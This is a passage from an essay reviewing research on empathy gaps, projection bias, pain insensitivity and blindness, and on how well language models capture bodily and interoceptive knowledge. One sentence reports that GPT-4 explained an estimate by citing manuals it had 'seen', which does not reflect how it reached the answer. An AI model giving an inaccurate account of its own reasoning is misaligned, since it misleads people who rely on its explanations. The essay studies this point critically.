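The shift between what people planned and what they chose on the day was larger than the empathy gap. Among people who were full on both occasions, 26% planned to have an unhealthy snack and about 70% took one, so a change in hunger can't explain the difference. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the extra appeal of anything available immediately. These people may have known what they would want and hoped to behave better. Either way, their plans were a poor guide to their choices, and a forecaster might have done well by counting what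 office workers take from a snack trolley.

### Thirst, craving and pain

In 2003, Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people who had just exercised or were about to start to read about three hikers lost without food or water. When they imagined themselves in the hikers' place, 92% of those who had just exercised thought thirst would be more unpleasant than hunger, compared with 61% of those about to start. Thirst clearly affected their answers, but it may also have improved them, because lack of water becomes dangerous much sooner than lack of food. The experiment had no answers from actual lost hikers for comparison, so it shows that people project their own state, but not that doing so made them less accurate.

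Other experiments have repeated the result, but found that it depends on how similar the other person seems. Bownds (2012), in *we dont project our visceral states*, reproduces the abstract of two experiments by Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth. People standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water did the same for thirst. Both effects disappeared when the other person held opposing political views. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, also found that thirsty people projected their thirst, especially if they had not been able to drink, and that perceived similarity mattered.

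Giordano, Bickel and colleagues (2002) studied heroin users who were outpatients taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. The patients were more likely to prefer a smaller amount of heroin now to a larger amount later before their scheduled dose than after it. They were also less patient about money before the dose. Loewenstein had argued that a visceral factor makes people impatient only for the thing they crave or for money that can buy it.

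That experiment measured how craving affected patients' choices, but not whether they could foresee the effect. Several of the same researchers, led by Gary Badger, tested foresight in 2007. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, thirteen recovering heroin addicts put a price on a second dose of buprenorphine, either two hours before their scheduled dose or right after it. The extra dose would come later that day or the following week. For the following week, their median price was about $60 before they had taken that day's scheduled dose and about $35 after. How they felt that day had no bearing on how useful a dose would be a week later, so at least one of the prices was a mistake. The lecturer warns about the sample size, and thirteen people are too few to show how large the error usually is.

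Michael Sayette and colleagues compared smokers' predictions with their later choices. Smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much money they would want to delay smoking during a craving.

The main experiments on pain and fatigue are by Loran Nordgren and colleagues, who asked people in 2011 to judge interrogation methods. People with an arm in ice water judged exposing a prisoner to cold more painful and less acceptable than people with an arm in lukewarm water did. Tired students likewise judged sleep deprivation more severely than rested students did. People who had taken their arm out of the ice water ten minutes before answering judged the cold much as if they had never felt it. In Cath's terms, they had gold knowledge of the pain, but it stopped influencing their judgement within minutes.

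Practice does not seem to correct the error either. Children who have just eaten salty pretzels tend to ask for water when choosing what to have the next day. Adults make a similar mistake, although other kinds of foresight improve as children grow up.

### Tired people predicting rested ones

Most of these experiments have no correct answer against which to check people's predictions, but *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2021) has one. In it, 1,566 people recruited online counted how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 symbols, a tedious task that took about 75 seconds per grid. Some participants, the workers, counted either 5 or 20 grids and then stated how many more they would do for a bonus. Others, the predictors, also counted 5 or 20 grids and then guessed the workers' average answer, earning more if they were accurate.

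Predictors in the same state as the workers were right on average. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers' willingness to continue by about 50%, and tired predictors underestimated fresh workers' willingness by about 21%. Workers made the same kind of mistake about themselves. After 5 grids, they overestimated by about 30% how much they would be willing to do after 20.

The fresh predictors erred partly because they had not yet learned how dull the task would become, and Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimate that this mattered about as much as projection. But ignorance cannot explain the later errors of predictors who guessed about fresh workers twice. They guessed accurately when they were fresh themselves. After 15 more grids, they knew more about the task, but they lowered their guesses by about 19% and became less accurate.

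Having a body therefore helped people predict the answers of someone in the same state, but made their predictions worse when the states differed. Someone who had never counted a symbol but knew the average answer after 5 grids and after 20 would have predicted more accurately than everyone whose state didn't match.

### Imagined flavours

If people predict what they will want by imagining it, hunger could distort their predictions by changing what they imagine. In *Assessing the relationship between food-related mental imagery and appetite* (2026), Hames, McCormack and colleagues tested whether hunger has this effect on imagination. Fifty-nine people, mostly young women, came to the University of Otago in New Zealand twice after fasting overnight. On each visit, they looked at pictures of eight snacks, from celery to doughnuts, and tried to imagine the flavour or texture of each. On one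 of the visits, they ate breakfast before doing this.

Participants rated imagined flavours as more vivid, and as easier and quicker to form, when they were hungry. Hunger had no significant effect on imagined textures. Over all the images, it raised vividness by just under 5 points out of 100. Participants also liked the foods more when hungry, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the difference. The ratings are self-reported, and the researchers excluded anyone who could barely imagine tastes. They did not ask anyone to predict what they would want later, so the link from imagery to the empathy gap is still a hypothesis.

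Their second experiment had 44 people imagine eating a chocolate cookie 30 times. The participants' liking for the cookies in the pictures fell from about 69 to 63 out of 100, but their ratings of a real cookie, which they tasted before and after, did not change. Someone who relied on the imagined cookie would have wrongly concluded that she had come to like cookies less.

### Theory or simulation

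Since the 1980s, philosophers have disagreed about how people predict one another. One view is that people apply a theory of minds, a large set of mostly unspoken generalisations, such as that people who have missed lunch will eat things they would normally refuse. Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman argued instead that people simulate other people's minds with their own. To predict what a hungry friend will order, a woman pretends to have his beliefs and desires and uses her own decision-making to choose a meal. She then attributes that choice to him instead of acting on it.

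Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols defended the theory view in 1992 by pointing to mistakes people make in predicting behavior. A simulation runs on a real decision-making system, so it should reproduce even the quirks that nobody knows about. But people often fail to foresee such quirks. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had picked their own lottery ticket asked for over four times as much to give it up as people given one at random, which few would expect. The empathy gap looks like another such failure. If the woman with the chocolate could simulate her own mind at six o'clock, she should know that she will break her diet. On the theory view, she fails to predict this because her theory of hunger is wrong.

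Simulationists reply that a simulation is only as accurate as its inputs. A woman who has just had lunch can pretend that it is six o'clock, but pretending does not make her hungry. Goldman later argued that people also have to keep their own present desires out of a simulation, and often fail. Heal avoids the problem by confining simulation to cases in which one thought leads rationally to another. On her view, people would need some theory to predict what tiredness or a drug does to someone.

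The experiments give simulation some support, because the errors lean towards the predictor's current state, and a stored theory of fatigue should not get worse over twenty minutes of relevant experience. But a defender of the theory view can reply that the theory includes a rule such as "other people probably feel as I do", which gives different answers as the predictor's state changes. If the rule applies only to people who seem similar, it also explains why people do not project their own state onto political opponents. To explain this, a simulationist would have to add that people do not bother to simulate their opponents, or that they correct the result.

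*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) proposes that people predict someone else's reaction by first predicting their own and then adjusting for differences between themselves and that person. In one of the studies of the lost hikers, 79% of participants mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. In another study, students read about a man with testicular cancer or a woman whose son nearly died at birth. Men rated how far they had put themselves in the mother's place at 0.98 on a scale from −3 to +3, and women gave 1.27 for the man with cancer. About half the students listed a similar experience, such as a serious flu or a boyfriend who cheated.

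People's reports of how they think are weak evidence, and a student who believes she is imagining herself as a cancer patient may be applying a theory without noticing. People probably use some mixture of theory and simulation, and Nichols and Stich themselves later defended such a mixture. If people predicted entirely by theory, a language model would differ from a person only in where its theory came from. To the extent that people simulate, they have a method that a language model lacks, but it is unreliable whenever their own state differs from the one they are imagining.

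### A forecaster that is never hungry

A language model has no current hunger or fullness to project onto the woman with the chocolate or anyone else, so the term for the present state drops out of the formula for projection. The model need not make this error for the reason people do.

Even without that term, however, the model needs an accurate value for what people want in the future state, which it has to get from records. Predictors who were as tired as the workers could guess the answer from how they felt, even though the task was new to them and they had no data on anyone else. A model would have no such way to guess for a task that nobody has written about.

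Something other than a body might also affect predictions the way a present bodily state does. For example, a long conversation about thirst could influence a model's later prediction about someone who has just had a drink. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by varying the earlier conversation and keeping the question the same.

### Whether people write mostly in cold states

A model with no hunger of its own could still inherit the errors of people who were not hungry when they wrote.

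1. People seldom write while they are very hungry, aroused or in severe pain.
2. At other times, they underestimate how strongly these states affect behaviour.
3. So most of what they write about these states understates the effect.
4. A model trained on their writing will understate it too.

Loewenstein holds that intense visceral factors narrow attention to whatever would relieve them. This gives some reason to accept the first step, since it would leave little attention for writing. The second step has experimental support. Loewenstein proposed that people gradually forget how much a visceral factor influenced them, until their own past behaviour puzzles them. In a 2006 experiment by Nordgren, Joop van der Pligt and Frenk van Harreveld, people took a memory test while in pain and later explained their performance. Those who were comfortable when they explained it attributed less of it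 to the pain than those who were in pain again. People who write memoirs or give dieting advice after dinner are similarly describing states they are no longer in.

This conclusion is still a conjecture, because the experiments measured judgements and memories. None of them examined how much ordinary writing comes from people in cold states, or whether a model learns those people's mistakes.

There are also reasons to doubt it. People sometimes write in hot states, for example when they post on a forum about wanting a cigarette. Text also records what people did, and a man who cannot understand why he relapsed may still report accurately that he did. Some writing overstates the effect of bodily states, as the popular accounts of hungry judges probably do. Research on the empathy gap is also in print, so a model could in principle learn to correct for the gap.

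In other cases, what people say about their desires is wrong whatever state they are in. Loewenstein repeats the neuroscientist Karl Pribram's account of a patient who had gained over a hundred pounds after brain surgery. Just before lunch, she said she was not hungry and did not want a steak. A few minutes later she pushed other patients aside at the table and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. When the examiners asked again, she still said she was not hungry. A model would wrongly learn from her answers that she had no desire to eat, but it would learn that she did from Pribram's description of her behavior.

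A researcher could test the conjecture using advance choices like those in Amsterdam. The researcher would describe office workers who have just had lunch and ask a model to estimate what share of them will take an unhealthy snack late one afternoon the following week. The estimate should be about 56% if the model learned from people's expectations of themselves, and nearer 88% if it learned from what people do. Since the original paper may be in the training data, the researcher would first need to collect new choices with different snacks.

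## People who lack a bodily experience and what they know of it

Everyone in the experiments on the empathy gap had presumably been thirsty, tired or in pain before, and many still misjudged people in those states. A few people have never had a particular bodily experience and have to learn about it from what others say and do. They are roughly real-life versions of Jackson's Mary, without her complete scientific knowledge, and are the nearest human comparison to a language model.

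### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have abnormal pain fibres and never feel physical pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested how well twelve people with the condition judge the pain of others. None of the twelve grimaced or pulled away when researchers pricked them, pinched them or heated their skin to 50 °C, as the blogger Neurocritic (2006) reports in *Misery and Empathy*.

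The patients and a larger group of people who feel pain normally read about situations such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite. They rated how much each would hurt someone else on a scale from 1 to 10, and the two groups gave similar ratings. The patients were also about as likely as the others to see pain in people's faces.

The patients watched video clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back, with no pained faces or cries. Compared with the other group, they rated the pain lower, disagreed more with one another, and found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

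One explanation is that the other two tests included somebody's report of pain. People often complain about dentists, and a grimace shows that something hurts. In the silent fall, the viewer has to infer the pain from how the body lands. If this explanation is right, a system trained on text should do well on injuries that people often describe and worse on unfamiliar ones. But twelve patients are too few to rule out a modest difference on the written test too.

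The patients may also have underestimated the skateboarder's pain by imagining themselves in the same fall, since they have fallen many times without pain. A language model has no memories of painless falls to project onto anyone.

Danziger and his colleagues also measured trait empathy, a person's general tendency to feel what others feel, and found similar scores in the two groups. The patients' judgements of pain from faces and accidents depended strongly on their empathy, but the other group's did not. Empathy seems to make up for the missing experience in people who have never felt pain, and people who have felt it seem able to judge it without much empathy.

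In 2009, Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people. According to CORDIS's *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy*, the participants looked at body parts in painful situations and at faces in pain, and imagined how the person felt. The patients' responses were normal in the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that respond both to one's own pain and to other people's. The researchers had expected weaker responses there.

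The patients could not have been simulating pain with their own pain circuits, though many researchers had taken activity in these regions as a sign that viewers do this. Later work also casts doubt on how specific the regions are to pain. Tim Salomons and colleagues found normal activity across them in two people who could not feel pain (covered in Health Imaging). *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes the reverse case, a man who still found pain distressing after losing much of both regions.

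Jarrett (2009) reports other differences between the groups in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*. Healthy people showed more bodily arousal when the two regions were more active, but the patients did not. In the patients alone, higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline brain areas that people use to take another person's perspective. Danziger told Science News that for the patients this process is "far from automatic" (*I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*).

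The patients have presumably felt grief and rejection, and may use those feelings to imagine the pain of a broken leg. In Cath's terms, this would give them silver knowledge of physical pain, whereas a language model without feelings has only bronze. The patients' good results are therefore weaker evidence about language models than they first appear. The patients also judged how much something hurts, which is not quite a question about desire, and were not asked how much a person in pain would pay for an anaesthetic.

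### What blind people know about colour

Colour is a stricter test, because nothing a person can touch or hear resembles it. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a blind man could learn to call marigolds yellow and still think yellow was a texture.

Blind people know more about colour than Locke thought. Many people blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. When Armin Saysani and colleagues (2021) asked people to place colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe, blind and sighted people gave similar answers. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people. Language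 evidently conveys much of how colours relate to one another.

A person can know a fact about colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarises a 2007 study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when they sorted the same items into groups. Similarly, a language model might answer correctly that exhausted people give up sooner but fail to account for exhaustion when predicting what a nurse will do after a night shift.

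### Learning from descriptions and working things out

Blind people could learn what things look like by remembering what sighted people tell them, for example that elephants are grey. They could also infer it from other knowledge, for example that a robin has feathers because it is a bird. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports a study designed to distinguish between these two ways of learning.

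Researchers gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The sighted people also described their piles. The researchers used these descriptions to calculate an index of how easy each property is to put into words. The index is higher when people use few words and agree on them. If blind people mainly remember descriptions, they should agree with sighted people most about the properties that are easiest to describe.

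| Property | How easily sighted people put it into words (index) | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, even though sighted people described colours in a word or two and mostly chose the same words.

The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they inferred what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. When Kim and her colleagues asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30% said the same of elephants. For sharks, this reasoning worked better than sight. Most blind participants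 said that sharks have scales, while most sighted people said they have skin. Sharks have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

The pattern has two other possible explanations. Blind people know shapes through touch, so a description of a shape may mean more to them than a description of a colour. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule this out. People may also seldom mention the colours of animals, since everyone they talk to can usually see them. In a reply to the study, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed large collections of text, including film subtitles, and concluded that sighted people's language is little help in learning typical animal colours.

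Later experiments tested what people can work out about colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind and sighted adults both expect two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars. According to Barratt, who wrote about the study for the British Psychological Society, blind people's inferences about objects that were new to them were also much like sighted people's. Because the objects were new, the blind participants could not have relied on remembered descriptions of them.

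In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4 trained only on text how many colours various objects were likely to have. Some of the objects benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and others do not, such as an instruction manual. Blind people's estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. To explain their answers, blind people tended to mention purposes, such as catching a child's attention, while sighted people often mentioned books they owned.

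GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. It also estimated more colours for the objects that benefit from them. It explained its estimate for the manual by saying that most manuals it had "seen" had a base colour, an accent colour and black text. It had seen none, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it reached the estimate. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it reasoned about the objects' purposes or relied on an enormous memory for text. GPT-4 is an old model, so its correlation with people is weak evidence about current models.

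Language models and blind people probably have different strengths in learning about colour. Hauptman and colleagues report that in one study only half of blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, whereas GPT-4 could give the colours of aardvarks and axolotls. A model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so it can store arbitrary facts that a blind person rarely hears. It is less clear whether a model can infer facts that are missing from its training text.

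A model can learn about hunger from text in the same two ways. It can remember that dieters often give in before dinner, but it has to infer the effect of an unusually late lunch. Such inferences can be wrong, as they were with the furry hippos. If a model infers that people who have not eaten want food, it will be right about most people but wrong about someone with a stomach bug.

### Bodily signals and the card game

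Blindness and insensitivity to pain limit what a person can sense, while the people studied by the neurologist Antonio Damasio seem to lack bodily signals that help with decisions. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, when a person considers an option, her brain partly re-creates the bodily state, such as a sinking stomach, that followed similar options in the past. This state marks the option as good or bad and steers her before she has finished reasoning. Damasio thought the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, links options to these states.

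Antonio Damasio's patient Elliot lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot did well on intelligence tests and could describe several sensible ways to handle a social problem, but he could not choose between them, and he made disastrous decisions about money and work. Sceptics see language models in a similar way, as able to discuss human choices fluently without being moved by any of the options.

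Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues built the Iowa gambling task to measure this difficulty. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, and some also carry a loss. The player does not know the payoffs:

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
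| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In 1997, the researchers measured sweating in ten healthy players and six patients with damage to the ventromedial region, and regularly stopped the game to ask what the players thought was going on. After about ten cards, the healthy players began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck. At 20 cards, none of them could say what was wrong with those decks. By about 50 they had a hunch, and by 80, seven of the ten could explain the game. The other three never could, but they still chose well.

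The patients never sweated before choosing a card, and they never reported a hunch. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

If bodily reactions steered players away from the bad decks before they knew which decks were bad, the players' accounts would leave out part of what guided them, and a language model trained on those accounts would miss it too. But in 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with more precise questions, asking players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well could nearly always report knowledge that justified their choices, and they often knew more than their choices reflected. Bechara and colleagues probably missed this knowledge because they had asked broad questions.

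Bechara and Damasio replied that their hypothesis never required the knowledge to be unconscious, and that Maia and McClelland had not explained why some patients knew the right strategy and ignored it. One possible reason is that the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to abandon an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore do poorly on the original task because they have trouble changing their minds, rather than because they lack bodily signals.

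These patients had damaged brains, but their bodies still sent signals. People with high spinal cord injuries provide a more direct test because they have lost much of the feedback from below the neck. North and O'Carroll found in 2001 that they played the game normally. The test is imperfect, since some signals still reach their brains through the vagus nerve and the blood. Damasio also allowed that the brain can imitate a bodily response without involving the body, which he called an "as-if" loop. This makes the hypothesis compatible with the spinal cord result, but weakens the claim that good decisions need feedback from an actual body.

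All of these studies measured how people chose for themselves, not how well they predicted other people's choices. Helen Steingroever and colleagues reviewed many studies in 2013 and found that healthy players often like deck B, where the loss is large but rare. A forecaster who only added up the payoffs would often be wrong, because they would expect healthy players to settle on decks C and D. They could learn about the preference for deck B from published results without ever having felt their own stomach sink.

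### A woman without fear

A patient known as S.M. has a rare genetic disease that destroyed her amygdala, a region on each side of the brain that helps people react to threats. Her statements about snakes did not predict her behaviour around them. She had told researchers for years that she hated and avoided them, but when Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake, stroked it and kept asking to touch more dangerous ones.

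In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues reported that S.M. panicked when she took a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. She gestured desperately for someone to take off her mask. Twin sisters with similar damage panicked too, but only 3 of 12 healthy people did. Although the three patients now knew what was coming, their bodies showed much less anticipation before a further breath than the healthy people's did.

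Carbon dioxide changes the chemistry of the blood, and the brain can evidently detect this and produce terror without the amygdala. S.M. had shown no fear of anything around her for decades, so anyone predicting from her past behaviour would have expected her to stay calm. The researchers also expected the patients to show less fear than healthy people, partly because experiments on mice had suggested that the amygdala itself detects the gas. The researchers had presumably all been short of breath at some time, but that did not help them predict her reaction.

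## Tests of what language models know about bodily and emotional experience

People who have never felt pain are rare, and researchers can ask each of them only a limited number of questions, while a language model can answer thousands. Psychologists have therefore given models the questionnaires they use to study how people connect words, pictures and events with sensations and feelings. Most of these tests measure what a model knows about states such as hunger or fear in general, not whether it can use that knowledge to predict real people's choices.

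### Sensorimotor norms

Many of the tests use sensorimotor norms, which are large sets of human ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each sense and part of the body. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words from 0 to 5 on six senses (touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and interoception) and on actions with five parts of the body, such as the hand and arm. Every list of words for the senses began with five clear examples, including "hungry". A second set of ratings, the Glasgow Norms, covers properties such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is and how easily people can picture it.

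The simplest way to compare a model with people is to compare their ratings on one dimension at a time. For interoception, for example, researchers rank the words by people's ratings, rank them again by the model's, and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The other method compares the geometry of concepts. It treats a word's ratings as coordinates, so that the distance between two words *v* and *w* is

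√[(v₁ − w₁)² + … + (v_k − w_k)²],

where *k* is the number of dimensions. Suppose people give "hungry" 5 for interoception and 1 for vision, "tired" 4 and 1, and "lamp" 0 and 5. Then "hungry" is 1 unit from "tired" and about 6.4 units from "lamp". Researchers calculate the distance between every pair of words, once from people's ratings and once from the model's, and correlate the two lists of distances. The result is high if words that are close together for people are also close together for the model.

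### Agreement on words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on about 4,442 words. It tested versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini that are now old. For each dimension, it checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as two people agreed with each other.

| Kind of dimension | Comparisons in which a model matched human agreement | GPT-4 alone |
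|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor, such as pleasantness | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

A match means only that the researchers found no reliable evidence that the model did worse. The geometry showed a similar decline. In the two OpenAI models, similarity to people was slightly lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, and much lower for movement. In the two Google models, it was much lower for both the senses and movement.

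Interoception is the sense that matters most for desire, and the models differed widely on it. The gap between how well people agreed with each other and how well the model agreed with people, measured as an effect size (d), was 4.06 for Gemini, 3.46 for PaLM and 1.84 for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4 it was only 0.11, which made interoception one of its four sensory matches. GPT-4 did much worse on hearing, at 1.11. The overall count of 4 matches in 24 comparisons is therefore misleading about interoception, because the best model had almost closed that gap by 2023.

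GPT-4's result is less impressive than it looks, though. People's ratings vary a good deal, so a model that always gives a typical rating can agree with each person better than people agree with one another. GPT-4 may also have used a shortcut. In the human data, words that score high for vision tend to score low for interoception, so a model could do fairly well by giving high interoception ratings to words for things people can't see. The ratings also measure how closely people connect a word with the inside of the body, not what the sensation makes them want. A model could rate "hungry" exactly as people do without representing how the appeal of chocolate changes between half past two and six.

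Xu and colleagues suggest that the models did worst on movement either because people seldom describe their movements or because concepts of action depend more on having a body. There is some evidence that people use their motor system to process action words. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, describes a 2005 experiment in which magnetic pulses to the arm area of the brain made people recognise arm words faster than leg words, while pulses to the leg area had the reverse effect. But the test was also harder for the models, because they got a description of the five body parts in words, while the human raters saw pictures. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), another comparison of models with these norms, leaves out the body-part ratings for this reason.

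GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, and its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the dimensions related to vision, although it was also more capable in other ways. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which can also process audio and video. On 3,611 words from the Lancaster Norms, both models' ratings agreed strongly with people's, but GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4. The models also tended to overrate how many senses a word involves.

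Newer models have produced similar results. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a different set of norms with 751 nouns and 14 dimensions. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was about 0.76, compared with an estimated human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models generally did better. These norms include emotion but have no separate dimension for interoception, so they don't show whether the newest models are better on hunger or nausea.

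### Missing knowledge or the wrong question

A model can score low because it lacks the knowledge or because the question failed to bring it out. The original Lancaster instructions use the phrase "to what extent do you experience" for each word. When Xu and colleagues used them, the model they were testing kept replying that it had no biological body, so they asked about "human beings" instead. Hollander, in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, kept the original instructions and concluded that models do poorly on the task. The wording may explain some of this, since a model that rates its own experience of hunger at zero is arguably right. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues also kept the original instructions, and their models failed to give a usable rating only 0.2% of the time.

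A little further training can also bring out a model's knowledge. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on human ratings of 2,358 English concepts. On an evaluation set of 1,572 concepts, the similarity between the model's geometry and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Tuning on Dutch ratings raised the score on English words to 0.577. Although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, similarity for movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

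Both versions tuned on ratings improved on all 11 dimensions, including interoception. A third version, tuned on sensory information in question-and-answer form, improved much less. It did no better than the original model on interoception and four other dimensions.

These results suggest that the model already had much of the information it needed. A few thousand ratings contain no direct information about how people experience words outside the set, and Dutch ratings contain none about English words. If the tuning had worked mainly by supplying missing facts, the question-and-answer version should also have benefited. It seems more likely that the model learned to turn what it had already picked up from text into ratings like people's.

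A sceptic could object that people with bodies supplied the ratings. Tuning may also have taught the model a few broad rules, such as that words for emotions score high on interoception, which would improve many ratings without adding much understanding of any one state. The original score of 0.192 is also partly due to the choice of a small model. A more informative experiment would tune a model on ratings that exclude hunger, thirst and tiredness, then test it on those three states.

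### What models mention without being asked

Models do much worse when nobody names the dimension. Chlapanis and colleagues also asked their 21 models to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, internal states and emotions, social content, and associations between words. They then correlated the models' mix of answers for each word with the mix people gave.

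No model's correlation with people exceeded about 0.37, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.97 between two groups of people. The three leading models produced far more word associations than people did and far fewer internal states and emotions. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. A language model sorted the answers, but the results hardly changed when humans re-sorted those of three models. The original list of nouns was German, so translation may have added some disagreement. However, a second experiment with 236 other abstract words gave a best score of about 0.33 against a ceiling of 0.91.

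The models do seem to contain this information. Chlapanis and colleagues searched the internal activity of Google's Gemma models for patterns that track categories such as sensory or social content. When they strengthened one of these patterns, the model produced more properties in that category. A prompt can have a similar effect. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that mentioning a sense in the prompt moves a text-only model's internal representations towards that sense.

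This matters for forecasts because a model can apply what it has learned about hunger if the prompt includes the woman's answer "very hungry", but has to consider hunger without being told about it if the prompt includes only the facts that it is six o'clock and she had lunch at two. The experiments on abstract nouns suggest that a model may do so less often than a person would, although they included no questions about food or about what anyone would choose.

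Stories are a more natural test, because the writer decides whether to mention a character's empty stomach. In *The Zero Body Problem*, Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) compared human stories from an online writing forum with stories that 19 models wrote from the same 1,000 prompts. They scored the words on twelve measures: six senses, five body parts and concreteness. Every model differed significantly from people on at least ten of them. Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most measures, while most Llama, Phi and Qwen models used less. The differences were small compared with the average scores, so a reader might not notice them.

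Hicke and colleagues suspected that human feedback teaches models to leave out sensory language. In a widely used set of paired answers, the answers people rejected contained more language about sight, touch and hand movements than the ones they preferred. The preferred answers contained more interoceptive language. But the interoceptive score also counts words for emotions, and one of the researchers' examples of a high-scoring sentence is about the capacity to love. People may therefore have preferred answers that mentioned emotions, not necessarily bodily needs such as hunger.

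### Where people feel beauty

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) separates emotions from bodily sensations more clearly, using responses to photographs. In the study, 511 people each saw 18 of 347 photographs. They rated each picture's beauty, chose the three emotions they felt most strongly from a list of 32, and clicked on an image of a body to show where they felt something. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions.

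Pictures that people found beautiful evoked stronger admiration, joy and satisfaction, and weaker disgust, anxiety and confusion. The models' emotion ratings largely followed the same pattern.

Craving was an exception. People's craving had no significant relation to how beautiful they found a picture. In GPT-4o's answers, craving was much weaker for beautiful pictures, while in Claude's and Gemini's it was much stronger. Abe and colleagues suggest that people separate bodily desires from the appreciation of beauty and that models may not. That could explain why craving rose with beauty in Claude's and Gemini's answers, but not why it fell in GPT-4o's.

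The models also failed to match where people felt beauty. In people, beauty was related only to sensations in the upper abdomen. Most of the models' answers lacked this relation and instead connected beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. People's excitement at a picture was related only to sensations in the lower abdomen, but the models tended to connect it with sensations all over the body.

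Few people would write that a photograph of a lake gave them a feeling in the upper abdomen. The link between the two appears only when researchers average thousands of clicks, so it is a plausible example of something about the body that ordinary text leaves out. Abe and colleagues argue more generally that sensations inside the body are hard to learn from language because people differ in how well they notice them and in the words they use to describe them.

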